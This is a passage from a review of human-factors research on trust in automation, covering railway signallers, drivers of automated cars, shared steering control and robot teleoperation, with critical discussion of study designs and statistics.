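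## Railway signallers and drivers of automated cars

Unlike the aviators in the laboratory, railway signallers can delay trains full of passengers if they don't correct a bad decision by the automation, and they have usually had years to learn when it is likely to make one.

### Signallers and Automatic Route Setting

Before a train can pass through a junction, someone has to set its route. On parts of the British railway, a system called Automatic Route Setting (ARS) has done this for several decades. It uses the timetable to set routes as trains cross the signaller's area, and decides which train goes first when some are late. In normal conditions, it can set the routes for every timetabled train.

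Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched signallers work with automatic route setting (ARS). Signallers can switch ARS off completely, but rarely do except in extreme disruption. Far more often they leave it on and overrule it in one place, either by disabling it over a section of track or by setting a route before ARS does. ARS doesn't show which route it is about to set, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in.

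This makes time in automatic mode, the usual measure in the milk plant, almost useless, since nearly every signaller would score close to 100 percent. Balfe and colleagues instead measured how much time signallers spent intervening. They observed 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions, three at each of eight workstations. An observer noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. All sessions ran from 4:30 to 6:00 in the afternoon, so the signallers at a given workstation dealt with nearly the same trains.

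| Activity | Average share of time (%) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48 | 16 | 73 |
| Quiet time | 22 | 4 | 66 |
| Planning | 11 | 3 | 23 |
| Intervening | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Communicating | 8 | 0.4 | 21 |

(Quiet time covers anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea.)

After the session, signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements on a five-point scale. Their average response to "I trust ARS" was neutral, though three strongly disagreed. They all agreed that ARS performs well when trains are running normally, but they thought it performs badly during disruption, and most considered it less competent than themselves.

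Taken literally, Lee and Moray's rule implies that most of these signallers should have set the routes by hand, but only one did. The rule was designed for an operator who chooses between two modes, whereas a signaller can leave the routine routes to ARS and set the difficult ones himself. ARS is therefore useful to him even if he would set routes better than it does.

### Trust and intervention

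To relate trust to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues compared each signaller with the others at the same workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for each activity. They excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption, which left 19 signallers. The eight who intervened least agreed more strongly with "I trust ARS" than the five who intervened most. This difference is equivalent to a correlation of about .60, with a 95% interval from about .07 to .86. The estimate is probably too high because the comparison omits the six signallers in the medium group.

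Balfe and colleagues also made 57 comparisons, testing 19 statements against each of three activities. About three would be significant by chance if trust were unrelated to behaviour. Nine were significant, seven of them for intervention, but none of those seven would remain significant after the standard correction for testing 19 statements. All seven are in the same direction, but a signaller who likes ARS will tend to give favourable answers throughout, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent results.

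A single session may also be a poor measure of how much someone intervenes. Three signallers happened to be observed twice. One behaved almost identically both times, and another behaved differently because of disruption. The third intervened at very different rates on two days when the same workstation was reportedly running smoothly. Balfe and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

They call the interventions disuse but did not judge whether each one was necessary. Since ARS performs badly during disruption, a signaller who overrules it may have well-calibrated trust in it. The time counted as intervention also includes some keyboard use in which signallers only requested information from ARS.

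How much signallers monitored the system showed no relation to their trust in it, contrary to what Muir and Moray found in the milk plant. This may be because the comparison combined active and passive watching. Signallers sat up and watched actively before and between interventions, and sat back and watched passively when little was happening. If distrust increases only active watching, the total might not change. Professional habit may also matter, since no signaller left his workstation for as long as three minutes, however much he trusted the system.

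### Why understanding mattered more than competence

In the milk plant, trust depended mainly on how competent operators thought the pump was. Signallers who intervened a lot and those who intervened little did not differ on any of the statements about competence. They did differ on two of the three statements about understanding: "I understand how ARS works" and "I understand why ARS makes the decisions it does". Those who intervened less also found ARS more predictable and were more likely to agree that it gives explicit information about what it is going to do.

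Balfe and colleagues conclude that trust in real, safety-critical automation may be fundamentally different from trust in a laboratory. The data also fit another explanation, that the signallers' opinions of the system's competence varied too little to explain differences in their behaviour. They all worked with the same mature system and agreed that it performs well in normal running. Muir and Moray, by contrast, gave each operator nine pumps, some of them faulty, so perceived competence could vary widely. The signallers' understanding of ARS did differ, so it could explain why they behaved differently.

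The test results for understanding were only slightly stronger than those for reliability. The largest t value for a statement about understanding was 2.85, compared with 2.43 for "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to". With 13 people, that difference is negligible, so the study gives good reason to include understanding in later research but doesn't establish that it matters more than reliability.

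Understanding could reduce intervention, since a signaller who knows that ARS will hold the freight train has no need to hold it manually. But intervention could also reduce understanding, because a signaller who sets a route early never finds out what ARS would have done. Gao and Lee described this difficulty for automation that operators can judge only by using it. Signallers with little understanding might keep intervening often because they learn little about ARS when they do.

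### Where drivers look

Drivers have had far less practice with automation than signallers, and most of the research on them concerns the first hour or so. The engineering body SAE defines levels of driving automation. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may do something else, such as watching a film, but must take over if the car sends a signal called a take-over request. A driver who looks away for a minute is therefore misusing a Level 2 car and using a Level 3 car as intended. (Systems that steer together with the driver raise separate questions.)

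In *Keep your scanners peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 35 people in a driving simulator while the car drove itself and they did a visually demanding task. Drivers who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with correlations of −.25 and −.27. If each driver counts once, the 95% interval around −.27 runs from −.55 to .07, so this result alone is suggestive at best.

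Another simulator experiment divided 40 drivers into two groups by how much they trusted the automation at the start. The more trusting group spent less time watching the road and more time on other activities. Trust rose in both groups during the experiment, as it usually does when nothing goes wrong.

Tenhundfeld and colleagues (2020) studied whether drivers let an automated parking system finish parking the car. Trust and use correlated at .47 among 23 people. This is one of the higher correlations in the literature, but its confidence interval runs from .07 to .74, which includes the average of .15 that Patton calculated across studies.

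### Take-over requests and failures

Unlike the milk plant operators, who could choose whether to use the automation, a driver isn't free to decline a take-over request. Trust can affect how fast the driver responds, and the request can also affect the driver's trust.

Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University measured how trust changed around take-over requests in two simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove along a motorway, and rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each overtaking manoeuvre. Trust averaged 5.52 before the first take-over request, 5.28 during the manual driving that followed, and 5.52 again after the car had resumed control and overtaken another vehicle. After a second request near the end, it fell from 5.86 to 5.47 and then to 5.27. The last rating came from a longer version of the questionnaire, which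 may account for part of the final drop.

Half of the participants also experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after one more successful manoeuvre. This quick recovery resembles the one described by the trust formula from Lee and Moray's pump experiment, where most of the lost trust returned on the first good trial.

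In the second experiment, Kraus and colleagues told some participants beforehand what could cause a malfunction and let them experience one during practice. When the malfunction later occurred, the informed drivers' trust hardly changed (5.75 to 5.67), while that of uninformed drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13. Only the second drop was statistically significant. However, the groups had 12 and 11 people, and Kraus and colleagues tested each group separately and did not test whether the two drops differed.

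Lee ran a similar experiment with 56 drivers aged 19 to 75, reported in the same thesis as the milk plant experiments. The simulated car had Level 2 automation, which could follow a lane, adjust its speed and overtake. On the third of four drives, the automation gave up control on a bend. Half of the drivers could see a reason, because thick fog had just appeared, while the rest saw no cause. Half of each group had received a detailed explanation of when and why the automation might give up control.

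On a 100-point scale, average trust was about 65 before the failure, 62 after it and 68 after the last, faultless drive. Trust fell by an average of 3.6 points both with fog and without, so the kind of failure made practically no difference. It fell by 2.1 points among drivers with the detailed explanation and by 5.1 among the others. This difference is in the same direction as Kraus and colleagues' result, but with 28 people in each group it could easily be due to chance. Twenty of the 56 drivers trusted the car more after the failure than before it.

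The experiment also shows how instructions can hide a relation between trust and use. Lee encouraged drivers to switch the automation on, and none of them tried to switch it off, although 13 of the 56 said after the first drive that they did not trust the car. Those 13 presumably kept using it because they had come to the laboratory to do so. Kraus and colleagues did not report behaviour, but suggested that later studies should.

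### When the road becomes riskier

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured trust, use and monitoring together. Forty people with little or no experience of automated driving drove a simulated Level 3 car three times along 33 kilometres of motorway. They could watch YouTube on a tablet and take control whenever they liked. During each drive, they rated their trust eight times on a scale from 1 to 7.

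The first drive was sunny and uneventful. On the second there was heavy rain, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half of their payment depended on how well the drive went. (They all received the full amount.)

| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time looking at the video (%) | 42 | 27 |

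Unlike in the two studies of risk that Hussein and colleagues cited, trust and reliance fell together here, as Lee and See's theory predicts.

The experiment can't show that drivers took over because they had lost trust. A driver who feels the car drift towards the next lane may grab the wheel at once and form an opinion about the system afterwards. There were four swerves and two extra take-overs, so taking over at every second swerve would account for the whole difference. Ebinger and colleagues compared averages and did not test whether the people whose trust fell furthest also took over most often. They also ran the drives in the same order for everyone. They argue that this worked against their hypothesis because trust normally grows with experience, and their argument seems reasonable.

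On the third drive the car twice swerved well into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by 31 percent after the early failure and 35 percent after the late one, a difference well within chance. Among the drivers with the early failure, trust began to rise again within seconds of the end of the second swerve and was still rising two ratings later. These drivers watched the road more when the car swerved, but their gaze, unlike their trust, returned to normal about as quickly as it had changed.

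If trust alone determined how much drivers watched the road, they should have kept their eyes on it for as long as their trust stayed low. The analysis included only 19 drivers, and Ebinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether monitoring really recovers faster or whether their measurements missed a gradual change.

More reliable automation can also make drivers less attentive. In a simulator experiment described in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), people trusted the system more when it gave false alarms than when it missed events, but missed events left them more aware of the situation and better at the task.

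### Changing trust by changing the introduction

With both the swerving car and the faulty milk pump, the machine's performance changed along with the operator's trust. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tried to change trust while keeping the machine the same. Forty people took a 17-minute simulated motorway drive in a Level 3 car. They heard one of two introductions, which were nearly the same, but one promoted trust by stressing the benefits of automated driving and the other lowered it by describing what could go wrong.

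The drive included three situations in which drivers might take over. In the first and third, they could take over, but nothing would happen if they didn't. In the second, they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle. Between these situations they had a separate visual task, and the researchers recorded where they looked.

The introductions changed reported trust as intended, with a medium-sized difference between the groups. Drivers whose trust had been raised looked less at the road and instruments and more at the other task. When the obstacle appeared, they took over an average of 1.15 seconds later, in which time a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels about 38 metres. Six drivers in this group hit the obstacle, and none in the other group did. With 20 people in each group, six crashes would all occur in the same group by chance about 2 percent of the time.

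The result for the two optional situations bears most directly on use, but it is unclear. According to the published abstract, the odds of overruling the automation were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the group with *raised* trust. This contradicts the theory and seems inconsistent with everything else that group did. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* (2019), a company's summary of the experiment, reports the opposite, with the lowered-trust group taking control 2.5 times more often.

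The two accounts may well describe the same numbers. If 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other took over, the first group would have done so 2.5 times as often, and its odds would be four times as high (1 to 1 against 1 to 4). The abstract would then have the direction wrong. This is a guess, so the experiment is only doubtful evidence about voluntary use, but it is still good evidence about monitoring and emergency responses.

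### Whether trust was the cause

The car and the road were the same for both groups, so the different introductions most likely caused the different behaviour. It is less certain that they did so by changing trust. People who have just heard about possible failures may watch the road because they know what to look for, or because they guess that the experimenter wants them to be careful. Either could change where they look even if their trust ratings stayed the same.

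A rough calculation gives this worry some weight. By convention, a medium difference in trust is about half a standard deviation. If a difference of one standard deviation in trust goes with a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation in monitoring, as Hergeth and colleagues' correlations imply, then the introductions should have changed monitoring by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Detecting a change that small would take roughly a thousand people per group, yet Körber, Baseler and Bengler found a difference with 20 per group.

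So either trust affects monitoring more strongly than the correlations suggest, or the introductions also changed behaviour in other ways. The first is quite possible, because crude ratings of trust weaken any correlation with behaviour. To separate the two, researchers could give a third group the same practical warnings without lowering their trust, for example by explaining both the failures and how well the car handles them. Kraus and colleagues studied a similar group, who learned in detail how the car could malfunction. Their trust before the main drive was only slightly lower than that of other drivers (5.19 against 5.33), and the difference was not statistically significant. Tracking these drivers' eyes would have helped to show whether knowing about failures makes people watch the road even when their trust has barely changed.

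Behaviour can change while rated trust stays the same. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a simulator study in which an in-car assistant asked drivers to take over. When drivers had to ask the assistant for information, they complied less often if only 67 percent of it was accurate than if all of it was. When the assistant volunteered what was happening and why, its accuracy made no difference to compliance. Ratings of trust did not change in either case. The paper calls compliance "behavioral trust", which makes the results sound more consistent than they are. Complying also meant driving by hand, so more trust in the assistant could lead to less use of the automation.

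Drivers have crashed in a real car as well as in Körber, Baseler and Bengler's simulator. On a test track, 76 people supervised highly reliable automation for half an hour while following another vehicle. That vehicle then pulled aside, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary car that the automation did not avoid. Drivers with high trust generally responded later than those with low trust, or not at all, and only drivers with high trust crashed. Some of them hit the object without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring people to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded.

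These drivers were not assigned to high or low trust, so the more trusting ones may also have been less attentive by nature. The simulator experiment doesn't have this weakness, and the track study used a real object that drivers could hit. Together, the two studies are fairly strong evidence that overtrust delays drivers' responses in an emergency. They provide less evidence about whether trust makes people switch automation on, because the automation was already driving when each emergency began.

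### Evidence from public roads

In *Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023), 30 people who had never used Level 3 automation tried Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in real traffic on a German motorway. They answered questionnaires about their acceptance of the system and their trust in it before and after the drive. This design can show how a first drive changes trust, but a single supervised drive reveals little about how often participants would use the system in their own cars.

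In *Do you trust me?*, drivers spent a couple of hours on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but was partly controlled by an experimenter in the back seat. When a hazard suddenly appeared and the car swerved to avoid it, the drivers rarely intervened. The researchers concluded, without asking the drivers, that most of them trusted the system. But a startled driver may do nothing for a second or two whether or not they trust the car, and the manoeuvre may be over by then.

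Owners of cars with partial automation have far more experience than any of these participants. *Trust in Automated Vehicles*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, summarises a survey by Nordhoff and colleagues in which drivers said that boredom or sleepiness rarely makes them switch partial automation off, but that they do so more often when they don't trust it. This is the same claim as the one from the milk plant, but here it rests on drivers' recollections of their own motives. A driver who switched the automation off because of roadworks, and would have done so in any car, may later remember doing so out of distrust.

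The recent simulator results support part of the older research. Ebinger and colleagues found that trust fell after a fault and then gradually recovered, as Lee and Moray had found with their pump three decades earlier. It is much less certain whether trust predicts how much of an ordinary commute people leave to the car. Testing this would take repeated trust ratings from owners over several months, matched to their cars' records of when the automation was on and whether the road allowed its use.

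## Steering and remote operation with control shared moment by moment

When a lane-keeping system steers together with the driver, one driver may follow every push of the wheel while another resists half of them, even though both leave the system on for the whole trip. Researchers who study the use of shared control therefore have to measure how much the person yields to the automation during the task.

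### Combining two commands

De Winter and colleagues distinguish two main ways of sharing control. In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both push on the same physical control, such as a steering wheel, so the person can feel the machine's input. In blended control, a computer combines the person's command with the machine's before the vehicle or robot moves.

The simplest blend is a weighted average:

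u = a × m + (1 − a) × h

Here m is the machine's command, h is the human's, and u is the command that the vehicle carries out. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control authority. (Some experimental systems change a according to the operator's estimated trust.)

Suppose a car is drifting to the right, the machine commands 4 degrees of steering to the left, and a is 0.5. A driver who agrees and also steers 4 degrees left will get 4 degrees left. A distrustful driver who thinks the car was fine where it was steers 4 degrees right, and the result is

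u = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0

The distrustful driver has cancelled the correction completely, although the automation is still on and a is still 0.5.

If a were 0.8, the same resistance would leave 2.4 degrees of the correction, and the driver would have to steer 16 degrees right to cancel it. The designer's choice of a therefore limits how much the driver's distrust can affect the car.

### What to count as use

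*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports several possible measures recorded in one driving simulator experiment. The most direct is conflict in steering torque (turning force), which is the product of the driver's torque and the machine's when the two oppose each other. If the machine applies 1 newton metre to the left and the driver applies 2 to the right, the conflict is 2. It is also 2 if the machine applies 2 and the driver 1, so the measure shows how strongly they oppose each other but not which applies more torque.

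They also counted takeovers and recorded the driver's largest torque and the car's average deviation from the machine's target path. If the car never leaves that path, the driver may be relying on the machine entirely or may be steering along the same path by choice. The combat identification studies had the same problem, because soldiers who agreed with their aid may have relied on it or reached the same answer themselves.

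Steering force can also be a misleading measure of trust, because strong guidance leaves drivers less steering to do whether or not they trust it. In *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), drivers applied less torque when the guidance was strong than in any other condition. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) proposes estimating reliance with a driver model that separately weights the road the driver sees and the guidance the driver feels.

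### Trust and resistance at the wheel

*Effects of trust in human-automation shared control* (Yin, Chai and colleagues, 2021) reports a driving-simulator study of 24 people who shared control of steering and speed with an automated system. The researchers used a questionnaire that divided trust into safety, efficiency and ease of control, and correlated each part with how people drove and where they looked.

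All three parts were more strongly related to drivers' gaze than to any other behaviour. Drivers who gave higher ratings for ease of control also had slightly less conflict with the machine over braking. Yin and colleagues call this decrease "gentle", and a gentle relation is hard to tell from none with only 24 people, because a correlation then has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant.

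Yin and colleagues also examined time to collision, the time the car would take to hit something if nobody changed course or speed. Drivers who spent longer looking away from the road had a lower minimum time to collision during the drive, and this relation was steeper when trust was high. Yin and colleagues conclude that overtrust leads to unsafe behaviour, especially in monitoring. The relation may be steeper because trusting drivers let the machine do more when they look away, while wary drivers keep a firm hold on the controls. But the researchers measured trust rather than manipulating it, so the trusting drivers may have differed in other ways too.

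In the experiment by George and colleagues, 24 drivers wearing virtual reality headsets overtook slower vehicles on a country road. The car held its speed at 50 kilometres an hour, and drivers controlled only the steering. Each driver did four trials with haptic shared control and four with traded control. With traded control, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed after the driver had stayed below that level for more than a second.

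In each of the eight trials, the machine steered towards a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. After each trial, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I trusted the automated vehicle during the driving task".

Drivers reported more trust under haptic shared control than under traded control. But the number of takeovers was unrelated to trust, and George and colleagues report no link between trust and torque conflict. They did find that drivers with more trust strayed further from the machine's path (slope = 0.24, p = .01), which is the opposite of what we would expect if trusting drivers give way more.

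The motorcycle may explain this result. Because the machine's path led to a collision, drivers could avoid one only by leaving that path, and those who found the machine easy to override may have trusted it more for that reason. The result could also be due to chance. George and colleagues related seven ratings to nine measures of behaviour, which makes 63 slopes, and about three of those would be significant even if no rating were related to behaviour. They treat the trust results as exploratory and advise caution.

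They had predicted another result in advance, and it is more convincing. With more torque conflict, drivers agreed less that the car "understood my intentions" (a slope of −0.34, p = .001). The car's controller followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver, so drivers seem to have judged the car partly by how much it pushed against them. If conflict also lowers trust, a negative correlation between the two would be ambiguous, because distrust could either cause conflict or result from it.

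Drivers may also resist a machine they trust if its guidance is unpleasant. *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018) compared steering torques of 1, 2 and 3 newton metres. Trust was lowest with the weakest torque and did not differ significantly between the other two, while ratings of disturbance rose with torque, from 18 to 33 to 51 points.

### When the experimenter sets the machine's share

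In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) used the blending formula to control a robot arm. Twenty-four people moved a small handle to guide the arm, which was in the next room, along a wavy line on a screen for ten seconds at a time. They also had to tap a rhythm on a keyboard. The machine's command was always the correct position on the line. Pan and colleagues gave the machine either a low or a high share of authority, and analysed the rounds in which a was 0.2 and 0.8. Participants were not told which setting they had.

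| | Machine's share 0.2 | Machine's share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Person's share | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average tracking error (cm) | 2.16 | 0.83 |
| Trust in the robot | lower | higher |

Participants trusted the robot more when it had a larger share of the control authority. They also said the task was less demanding at that setting, although neither their pupil measurements nor their tapping errors differed clearly between settings.

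Trust was lower when tracking went badly, with a correlation of −.56 between trust and tracking error. This comes from 48 pairs of values, one from each person at each setting, and much of it reflects the difference between the settings. Pan and colleagues' effect sizes imply that the setting itself correlated with error at about −.86 and with trust at about .49. If trust and error had nothing else in common, they would still correlate at

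−0.86 × 0.49 ≈ −.42

The remainder may mean that people who tracked badly at a given setting also trusted the robot less.

The experiment shows that automation can affect trust, because trust changed when the researchers changed the robot's share of control. It can't show whether trust affects use, because participants could not choose the share. Someone who distrusted the robot when its share was 0.8 could not lower it to 0.2. A similar experiment in the milk plant would make every operator run the pump in automatic mode and then ask how much they trusted it.

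The robot was also extremely good at the task, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have been more comfortable with better performance. If the robot had followed the wrong line, people would presumably have trusted it less as its share of control increased.

Participants could still have deferred to the robot by steering less carefully, and the average errors allow a rough check. If the robot's command is exactly right, the error in the blended command is the person's own error multiplied by their share of control. Dividing the average errors by that share puts the person's own error at 2.7 centimetres at the low setting (2.16 / 0.8) and 4.2 centimetres at the high one (0.83 / 0.2). People's own input therefore appears to have been less accurate when they had a smaller share of control.

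This could mean they left more of the work to the robot, but there are two other explanations. The screen showed where the arm was, so people saw less error to correct at the high setting. Any lag in the arm's movement would also add to the measured error, which the calculation multiplies by five at the high setting. Recording the handle's position separately would show how far each person's own command was from the line, and researchers could compare that with the person's trust.

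### When the operator sets it

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a water bottle or to a golf ball on a tee. They could turn a dial at any time to set the machine's share of control, *a*, anywhere from 0 to 1.

In 54 percent of the 192 trials, the average share was at or near 0.5. It was near 1 in 20 percent, and participants kept full control in only 5 percent. But the dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two thirds of trials participants did not change it while the arm was moving. Collier and colleagues suggest that using the dial during the task took too much attention, and acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the choices. Starting the dial at different values would show how many people preferred an even split.

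In an earlier part of the session, the researchers had set the robot's share of control themselves. As that share grew, participants felt less that they were causing the arm's movement (their "sense of agency"), and the arm took a shorter path. Across these trials, a stronger sense of agency went with a longer, less efficient path (r = .52). Some people may accept a worse path to keep the feeling of control, although many designers assume that people will want whatever help improves performance. This preference would reduce their use of the automation even if they trusted it completely.

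Collier and colleagues also propose a measure of disagreement that a computer can calculate during the task: the angle between the direction the person commanded and the direction the arm moved. If the person commands a move straight ahead and the robot commands a move directly left at the same speed, the angle is 45 degrees when a is 0.5 and about 76 degrees when a is 0.8. Because the angle depends partly on a, a fair comparison of disagreement between people requires the same value of a for everyone.

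Collier and colleagues did not ask participants about trust. Pan and colleagues did, but they offered no choice. An experiment with both a dial and a trust rating would be the closest shared-control equivalent of the milk plant experiments.

Two recent robot studies recorded both behaviour and opinions, though neither used a dial. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 18 people used a joystick to work with a robot arm. The researchers measured their joystick input and asked how trustworthy the robot's behaviour was. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 25 people, which recorded their joystick input, the robot's prediction of what they wanted, and their ratings of the robot's behaviour. With data like these, researchers can test whether the same person gives less joystick input in trials where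 they trust the robot more. They would need to allow for how well the robot did in each trial, since a robot that heads for the right object needs less correction however much the person trusts it.

In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could reject an AI system's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully. Across 392 trials, participants tended to delegate more in trials where they trusted the AI more (a rank correlation of .52). They still kept some control in 79 percent of the trials where their trust was high, mostly by verifying, and delegated fully with low trust in only three trials. In this experiment, trust was nearly necessary for full delegation but far from sufficient. The task involved no steering, so the result may not carry over to sharing control through a joystick.

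### When the robot can take control as well

Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, studied robots that can change who is in control. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, this control is traded, because it passes back and forth between operator and robot. Because the robot can also start a switch, time in automatic mode does not reflect only the operator's choices.

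Twenty people guided a simulated rescue robot to a victim and back, five times each. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it drive itself. Only the operator could switch between these modes for ten of the participants, while for the other ten the robot's software could also switch, and did so when the robot was moving much less effectively than it would under an ideal planner. In each trial, the researchers disturbed the robot's laser scanner for 30 seconds and, at another time, gave the operator 30 seconds of puzzles about rotated objects.

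After each trial, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale. In the mixed-initiative group, average trust rose from 4.6 after the first trial to 4.9 after the last, which was statistically significant. In the other group it rose from 4.35 to 4.55, which was not. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people became more familiar with a robot that took an active part. But the increases of 0.3 and 0.2 are nearly the same, and the study did not test whether they differed.

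The robot drove itself 77 percent of the time in the mixed-initiative group and 80 percent in the other. Trust was not significantly correlated with this share in either group. This is weak evidence against a link, because with ten people a correlation has to be about .63 to reach significance, and nearly everyone's trust was close to the top of the scale. The task also gave operators good reasons to switch that had little to do with trust. It made sense to let the robot drive while they were busy with puzzles and to take over when they could see that the scanner was failing.

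Operators' ratings of shared understanding, or how well they and the robot perceived each other's intentions, were more closely related to behaviour. In the mixed-initiative group, operators who gave higher ratings started fewer switches (correlation −.66) and finished sooner (−.72). Similarly, railway signallers who understood automatic route setting intervened less. However, Chiou and colleagues compared three kinds of rating with at least six measures in two groups. Three of these correlations were significant, and about two would be expected to be significant by chance.

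Personality may affect resistance too. Chiou and colleagues cite an experiment by Acharya and colleagues in which people who strongly believed they controlled events in their lives gave a shared-control robot more commands and often conflicted with it. In Chiou and colleagues' group where only the operator could switch, people who held this belief more strongly trusted the robot less (−.67) but did not let it drive significantly less.

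### Whether sharing avoids the problems of trading

De Winter and colleagues disagree about whether drivers should share control or trade it, and wrote their paper as a debate. They start from six problems with automation. People lose track of the situation or the system's mode, they lose manual skill, and their workload swings between too little and too much. They may also take more risks because they feel protected. The other two problems are misuse and disuse.

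Abbink argues that these problems come from trading control. A driver who only supervises has to take over suddenly when the automation reaches its limits. Sharing the steering lets the driver feel what the automation is about to do and correct it without switching it off. Abbink expects this continuous contact to keep drivers using their skills and to help them calibrate their trust.

The most striking evidence for shared control is a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all the drivers who had been supervising the automation left the road. Abbink's argument for shared control applies only while the driver is responsible for the car's safety. Once manufacturers accept responsibility whenever the automation is active, Abbink also prefers trading control to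 sharing it.

De Winter replies that sharing control has small benefits and many of the same problems. In one simulator study, shared steering reduced drivers' average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. But drivers also went faster with it, averaging 113 kilometres an hour compared with 106 without it, which may have offset some of the extra safety. The guiding force can also be too faint to feel, and then the driver may not know whether the system is on.

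De Winter also objects that the driver and the machine can conflict. No system can predict drivers' intentions perfectly, and if the machine begins to overtake when the driver wants to stay in lane, the two will push against each other. In a study of commercially available cars, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because of discomfort. Some drivers will turn the assistance off and get no benefit from it. Trust could therefore affect both whether drivers leave the system on and how much they give way to it while it is on.

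De Winter's strongest numbers concern emergency steering. Suppose automation steers correctly in 99 percent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 percent. Using results from a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, de Winter estimates the crashes in 1,000 emergencies:

| Design | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| Machine takes full control | 10 |
| Sharing, with strong guidance | 55 |
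| Sharing, with weak guidance | 228 |

The blending formula helps to explain this. A startled driver can't cancel a correct manoeuvre when a is 1. At lower values, the driver can cancel the machine's correct manoeuvres as well as its wrong ones, and in this example the correct ones are 99 times as common.

However, the estimate assumes an emergency already exists, so it leaves out crashes that a machine might cause by swerving wrongly on an empty road, where a driver sharing control could have prevented the swerve. Flemisch and colleagues' experiment shows what happens after a failure but not how often failures occur. Choosing between the designs on safety grounds would require both rates.

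George and colleagues' experiment gives Abbink some support. When the car headed for the motorcycle, drivers reacted sooner under haptic shared control, and the minimum time to collision was longer. The reaction times are hard to compare because they were measured to the start of a torque conflict in one mode and to the driver taking over the steering in the other. Time to collision is better evidence because it was defined the same way in both modes, though the difference was only moderately significant (p = .03). Another limitation is that the automation failed in every trial, and the instructions had warned drivers that it might.

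*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage with a telepresence robot, which carries a camera so that someone can look around a distant place. People guided a simulated robot through a forest with pools of toxic waste that it couldn't detect. With shared control, the robot always drove, but the person could shift its planned path to one side. With switching, the person could take over completely. An earlier version of the shared system had made people feel they were "fighting against the robot", so the researchers made the new one keep the requested path for longer.

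Kalliokoski and colleagues ran two experiments with 20 people each, and in the second, participants also had to spot animals. Neither experiment showed a significant difference between shared control and switching in workload, travel time, exposure to the waste or the feeling of control. Switching was preferred by 11 of the 20 people in the first experiment and 10 of the 20 in the second. The researchers conclude that there is truly no difference, but their data don't rule out one large enough to matter. In the first experiment, shared control lowered average workload by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from a reduction of about 10 points to an increase of about 5.

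Petermeijer, the third participant in the debate, proposes that the better design depends on how complicated the surroundings are. On a quiet motorway, the automation can warn the driver early enough for a safe handover, so trading control works well. In city traffic the warning often can't come early enough, so sharing control is better, because a driver who is already steering can correct a mistake at once. The two recent experiments fit this proposal, since the motorcycle left drivers little time and the telepresence robot normally moved at only a metre per second. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to test it.

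Petermeijer particularly doubts Abbink's claim that physical contact with the wheel keeps a driver's attention on the road. There is little evidence for it, and someone who has used shared control for months may be thinking about something else while their hands are on the wheel. This worry is reasonable because Yin and colleagues found a link between trust and gaze in drivers who were sharing control.

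## How strong the link between trust and use is across studies

Most of the correlations described so far came from a few dozen people or fewer, so an average over many studies should be more reliable than any one study. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. They found that the average was quite low, which means that people who trust automation more than others do not necessarily depend on it more.

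An earlier version of the review, in Patton's dissertation from the year before, lists every correlation. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's annual conference for papers that combined "trust" with "dependence", "compliance" or "reliance". A paper qualified if it measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence through behaviour. Fourteen articles qualified, and Patton left out many others because they reported too few statistics.

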